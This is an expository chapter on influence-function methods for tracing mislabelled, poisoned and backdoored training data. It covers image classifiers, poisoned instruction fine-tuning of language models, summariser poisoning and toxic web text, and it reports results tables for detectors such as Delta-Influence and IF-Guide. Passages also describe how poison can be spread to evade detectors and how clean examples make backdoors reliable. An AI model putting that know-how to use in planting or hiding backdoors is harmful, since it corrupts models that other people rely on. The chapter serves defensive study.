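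Loss is a less reliable guide because training on a mislabelled point pulls the model towards it, which lowers the point's loss. In the earlier line fit to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), suppose the 6 is a typing error for 3. The loss is 0.57 on the mistyped point and 0.83 on (2, 2), so someone checking by loss would start with a correct point. Self-influence allows for how far each point has pulled the line towards itself. The self-influences of the three points are −0.09, −1.42 and −2.21, so the mistyped point has the largest magnitude and would be checked first.

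A high influence score does not always mean that a record is wrong. In the hospital model described earlier, the four records that most influenced a mistaken prediction about a child were all correct. They belonged to the only children left in the training data after Koh and Liang deleted 20 others, none of whom had returned to hospital. This deletion caused the mistake. Three of the remaining children had returned to hospital, and their records pushed the model towards the mistake, while the fourth child's record pushed against it. Deleting those three records would improve this prediction but leave the model with only one child to learn from, so collecting more children's records is a better remedy.

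### Tracing a bad output to poisoned examples

Suppose a digit classifier reads every 7 with a white square in the corner as a 1. A developer who notices one such mistake can use it as the query, with the wrong label "1" as the output to explain. The developer scores all the training examples, removes those that contributed most to the wrong label, retrains the model and tests it again. Instead of retraining, the developer can use an unlearning method, which adjusts the existing model to cancel the effect of chosen examples.

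Poisoned data is harder to find than random label errors. If 500 training images with a white square all have the label "1", the model can easily fit them all, and removing one leaves 499 with the same square and label. Each may therefore have a low loss and a small self-influence. Finding only some of them may not be enough. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which removing a random half of the poisoned images did not stop even a simple attack of this kind, but removing all of them did.

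The developer also has to know of at least one bad output. An attacker who plants a trigger can keep it secret until the model is in use, and ordinary tests will not reveal it. A known poisoned training image is not a reliable substitute for a misclassified test image. When Li and colleagues started from a poisoned image, they found only 8.4% of the poisoned data in one case, and the attack still worked after retraining.

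### What the standard scores missed

Li and colleagues tested EK-FAC, TRAK and their own method, Delta-Influence, on two sets of 50,000 small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They poisoned the training data of a ResNet-18 network in three ways:

- **BadNet** adds a small patch to the corner of some images and changes their labels.
- **The frequency trigger** spreads a faint pattern over the entire image and also changes the label.
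- **Witches' Brew** makes faint changes to images but keeps their correct labels. It uses gradient matching to make the model misclassify one chosen test image.

Poisoned images made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% of CIFAR-100, except in the BadNet attack, which needed a larger share of CIFAR-100 to work. For each attack, the methods started from one misclassified test image. In the table, "found" is the share of the poisoned images that a method flagged, and "precision" is the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

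| Data and attack | EK-FAC found | EK-FAC precision | TRAK found | TRAK precision | Delta-Influence found | Delta-Influence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 100% | 2.9% | 70.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 49.8% | 1.0% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 67.1% | 2.8% | 93.6% | 1.9% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 96.8% | 0.9% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 100% | 2.9% |
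| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 48.0% | 0.2% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 70.0% | 3.2% | 100% | 1.4% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

EK-FAC and TRAK often missed much of the poison and flagged far too many clean images. EK-FAC had to flag about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, to find all 500 images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10. TRAK found half of the Witches' Brew images in CIFAR-10 by flagging about half of the dataset, which is no better than chance.

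*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that poisoned 1% of the training images and succeeded almost every time. Influence-based methods had trouble retrieving the poisoned images behind each wrong prediction, while the paper's own method, which does not use influence functions, found nearly all of them.

### Measuring the change in influence

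Delta-Influence uses EK-FAC scores but looks at how they change when the query changes. It gives the misclassified image x a random new label and alters it slightly, for example by blurring or rotating it. For each training example z, it then calculates

ΔI = I(z, altered query) − I(z, original query).

If the image stays the same and only the label changes, from the model's wrong answer t to a random class c, we can work out what this difference measures. The loss is −log p_t for the first label and −log p_c for the second, where p_t and p_c are the probabilities that the model gives them. ΔI is therefore the influence of z on

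log p_t − log p_c,

the model's preference for the wrong answer over the random one. A poisoned example strengthens this preference, so its ΔI is positive.

Using the difference between the two log-probabilities helps when the model is confident in its mistake. If p_t is 99.9%, the loss on the wrong label is close to zero and so is its gradient. The ordinary influence scores are then all small, and errors in the curvature estimate can easily change their order. The difference between the log-probabilities still has a large gradient.

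Clean images of class t can also strengthen the preference for t over c, so one comparison is not enough. Delta-Influence repeats the calculation with several labels and alterations, and flags an example only if its score changes strongly in nearly all of them. On CIFAR-100 with BadNet, changing only the label gave a precision of 3.1%, changing only the image gave 7.6%, and changing both gave 37.3%.

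Li and colleagues describe the poisoned examples' scores as falling, which they call "influence collapse". Under their printed formula, the scores should rise, because a helpful example starts with a negative score. They presumably used the opposite sign in their calculations. This would not change which examples the method flags.

### Removing the poison

Li and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after they removed the flagged images and retrained. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases in the table and EK-FAC in three. Delta-Influence also preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy on clean images, even though most of the images it removed were clean. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, it removed the 500 poisoned images and about 3,300 clean ones, or 6.6% of the clean data. Removing that much clean data usually has little effect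 on a model's accuracy.

Surprisingly, when Li and colleagues removed just 19.4% of the poisoned images in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the attack stopped working completely. When they instead removed the other 80.6%, it still worked every time. They concluded that only a few of the poisoned images were effective. This is plausible, but the first removal also took out about 2,800 clean images, while the second took out only poisoned ones, so the missing clean images might explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, they would need to remove the same clean images in both cases.

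On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the precision for BadNet was 49% with one misclassified test image and 67% with ten. These figures are much higher than those for CIFAR-10, but 10% of the training data was poisoned, and precision rises with the share of poison even if the detector gets no better at recognising clean data. At 49% precision, the method still flagged about 12% of the clean images, a higher rate than for the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10.

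Li and colleagues also tuned the detection thresholds on a small validation set, using measures of how well each method separated poisoned from clean examples. A developer investigating an unknown attack would have to choose the thresholds without this help, because they wouldn't know which examples were poisoned.

False alarms also affect the choice of unlearning method. Two methods worked best: retraining from scratch, and a quicker method that continues training without the flagged images so that the model forgets them. SCRUB trains the model to do worse on the flagged examples, and SSD weakens the parameters most closely tied to them. Both removed the attacks but lowered accuracy, because they also damaged what the model had learned from wrongly flagged images.

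Fast unlearning can also leave most of an attack in place. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) tested this in federated learning, where several participants train one model without pooling their data. One malicious participant planted a backdoor that worked 84% of the time. Reversing the participant's influence with a fast approximation took four seconds but lowered the success rate only to 71%. A slower reference method took 31 minutes and lowered it to 10%.

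### Poisoned instructions and summaries

Influence scores are well suited to fine-tuning datasets for language models, because these are much smaller than pretraining corpora and each example matters more. *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applied the scores to poisoned instruction data that can cause harmful responses across a range of tasks. *f-INE* (2025) illustrates how much such scores can miss. The researchers added biased instructions to a fine-tuning dataset to make a model more negative about either Joe Biden or abortion. Their method, which accounts for random differences between training runs, ranked just over 60% of the poisoned instructions about Biden in the top fifth of the dataset. LESS, which compares gradients, ranked 44% there, and a random order would rank 20%. Even with the better method, a developer who deleted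 the top fifth of the dataset would leave nearly 40% of these poisoned instructions in place.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, added a second check to reduce the false alarms. They studied models that summarise documents, and poisoned the training summaries in four ways: reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing facts and introducing social bias. Their defence calculates influence with DataInf, a fast approximation, and keeps the 20% of examples with the largest scores in either direction. Other programs then check these summaries for signs of the four attacks, for instance by comparing a summary's sentiment with the document's.

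With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and the attack. After the second check, precision was between 86% and 96%. The best result for reversed sentiment was on BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model, with a precision of 95% and a reported recall of 93%. But the second check looked only at the top 20%, which contained 86% of the poisoned examples, so the reported recall must leave out the other 14%. The full procedure probably found about 80% of the poisoned examples. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the clean examples. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this is for a separate test that identifies poisoned models from their behaviour, without using influence.

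It is unclear how much of this success came from the influence scores. Flagging the entire top 20% would give a precision of only about 43%, so the second check accounts for much of the success. A developer could run the same programs on the entire dataset without calculating influence, but Thota and Nilizadeh did not include this in their comparison. The programs also have to look for the right kind of attack, which the developer may not know in advance.

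For smaller models, unlearning took 14 minutes and removed the bad behaviour in 85% of cases, while retraining took 18 minutes and removed it in all of them. Unlearning saved more time for models with billions of parameters, where it took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours. These times don't include calculating the influence scores.

### Toxic passages in web text

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from web text that nobody planted. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to find the training text that makes language models produce toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text. Their query was the average gradient over many toxic completions, because no single completion represents every kind of toxicity. They then removed the documents with the highest EK-FAC influence and retrained the model.

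This hardly worked. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Coalson and colleagues identified two problems. Influential documents contained many common words and punctuation marks that help with any text, toxic or not. A long document could also contain one toxic sentence among hundreds of harmless ones, so a single score for the document hid the part that mattered. They therefore subtracted the average gradient for harmless completions and scored every token separately. With the sign used here, the score of token j is

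−(∇L_toxic − ∇L_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token j),

where the first two gradients are averages over toxic and harmless completions. A strongly negative score means that learning to predict the token makes toxic completions more likely relative to harmless ones. The subtraction serves the same purpose as in Delta-Influence, cancelling out influence that has nothing to do with the bad behaviour.

Picking the tokens with the most extreme scores was still ineffective, so IF-Guide first ranks documents by how many extreme tokens they contain and how extreme those tokens are. It then selects tokens and their immediate neighbours from the top documents, stopping at 2% of all tokens. The selected tokens stay in the text, but IF-Guide penalises the model during training for giving them a high probability.

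The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. It compares IF-Guide with ordinary training and with deleting documents that a toxicity classifier flagged. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary training | Toxic documents deleted | IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
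| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 25.8 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5% | 33.4% | 8.5% | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 17.8 | 23.0 |

IF-Guide greatly reduces toxicity, but it also makes the bigger models much worse at predicting text. Both billion-parameter models trained with it predicted text less well than an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training set. When they used IF-Guide only to fine-tune models that had already been pretrained normally, perplexity rose by at most 6.5%.

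The same classifier also chose the toxic queries and judged the results, which may overstate the method's benefit. With a different classifier, designed to detect subtler toxicity, the share for Pythia-1B fell from 56% to 23% with IF-Guide and to 41% with deletion of toxic documents. IF-Guide still did better, but by a smaller margin. It differs from deletion both in selecting text by influence and in penalising that text in training, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the influence scores.

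IF-Guide is practical for a billion tokens but would take much more computing power for a full pretraining corpus. Scoring that many with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one H100 processor. Switching to the smaller Pythia-160M and faster arithmetic cut this to 7.5 hours with little loss of effectiveness. At that speed, 10 trillion tokens would take 75,000 hours (more than eight years) on one processor, though a developer could divide the work among thousands. The resulting selection can be reused for other models.

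### False alarms and attacks on the detector

Even a small false-positive rate causes problems when poison is rare. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a corpus of 10 million, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean documents. It would flag about 500,000 documents, and only one in 2,000 of those would be poisoned. A developer could not check them all by hand, and deleting them all might remove rare and useful text. Unusual examples tend to have high influence whether or not they are harmful, as the children's hospital records did.

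Attackers can also design poison to avoid high scores. Thota and Nilizadeh tested a version of their attack that spread the poisoned summaries evenly across high, medium and low influence, and the defence's recall fell from 90% to 74%. The poisoned examples are less effective on average in this version, but an attacker can make up for that by planting more of them.

The rankings are not very stable. Researchers have found that small changes to an input can reorder its most influential training examples even when the model's prediction stays the same. The inverse Hessian amplifies directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so a change too small to affect the prediction can greatly change the scores. Delta-Influence uses this instability to detect poisoned examples, because their scores change consistently across alterations while those of clean examples vary. But someone who controls the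 query could use the same sensitivity to hide the poison or make clean data look suspicious.

Scoring examples one at a time can also miss how they work together. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples alone does not always implant a backdoor, but that adding clean examples of the same task and format can make the attack reliable. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can't learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. The clean examples supply the missing contrast, so they are part of the cause even though nothing is wrong with them. A developer who tests only the suspicious examples could wrongly conclude that those examples are harmless.

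Some defences filter the data before training, so they don't need a known bad output. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used an influence analysis to identify what poisoned image–text pairs must have in common. Many poisoned pairs have to push the model in the same direction, so they tend to repeat phrases or link very different pictures to similar text. TraceGuard looks for these patterns without calculating gradients or training the model. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed clean data even when there was no poison.

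### Certificates

Data may be unsafe even if a detector finds nothing. A poisoning certificate guarantees a limit on how much any attack could change a model's predictions, provided the attacker alters no more than a stated amount of data. It does not identify poisoned examples or establish whether there are any.

Suppose an attacker can change one y value in the three-point line fit by at most 1. Changing the third point has the largest effect, moving the slope by up to 3/14. At x = 4, the fitted line predicts 6.57, so no such attack can move the prediction outside the range from 5.71 to 7.43. The influence formula is enough to certify this range because the slope depends linearly on the y values. In a neural network, the formula gives only an estimate, so a real attack could do more damage than the formula predicts.

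Developers can get a guarantee for more complex models by dividing the data into separate parts, training a model on each and letting the models vote. An altered example can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models classify an image as a 7 and 30 as a 1, an attacker has to alter at least 20 examples to produce a tie, so altering 19 or fewer can't change the prediction. But the developer must train 100 models, each on a hundredth of the data, and run all of them to make a prediction.

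*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides certificates for a single model trained in the usual way. It starts with a limit on the attack, such as changing at most 100 examples and no pixel by more than a set amount. At each training step, it calculates a range for every parameter that includes the result of any permitted attack. If all the parameter values in the final ranges give the same prediction for a test image, no permitted attack can change that prediction. For backdoors, the calculation must also cover every trigger the attacker could add to the test image.

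These ranges are usually wider than necessary because they include combinations of parameter values that no real attack could produce. The excess can build up over many training steps until the certificate rules out nothing. The exact search by Sosnin and colleagues, so far limited to small linear models, avoids this by encoding the attack, the entire training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst possible attack and the exact limit on its damage. However, each certificate applies to only one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data, and does not cover an attacker who alters even one example more than the stated limit.
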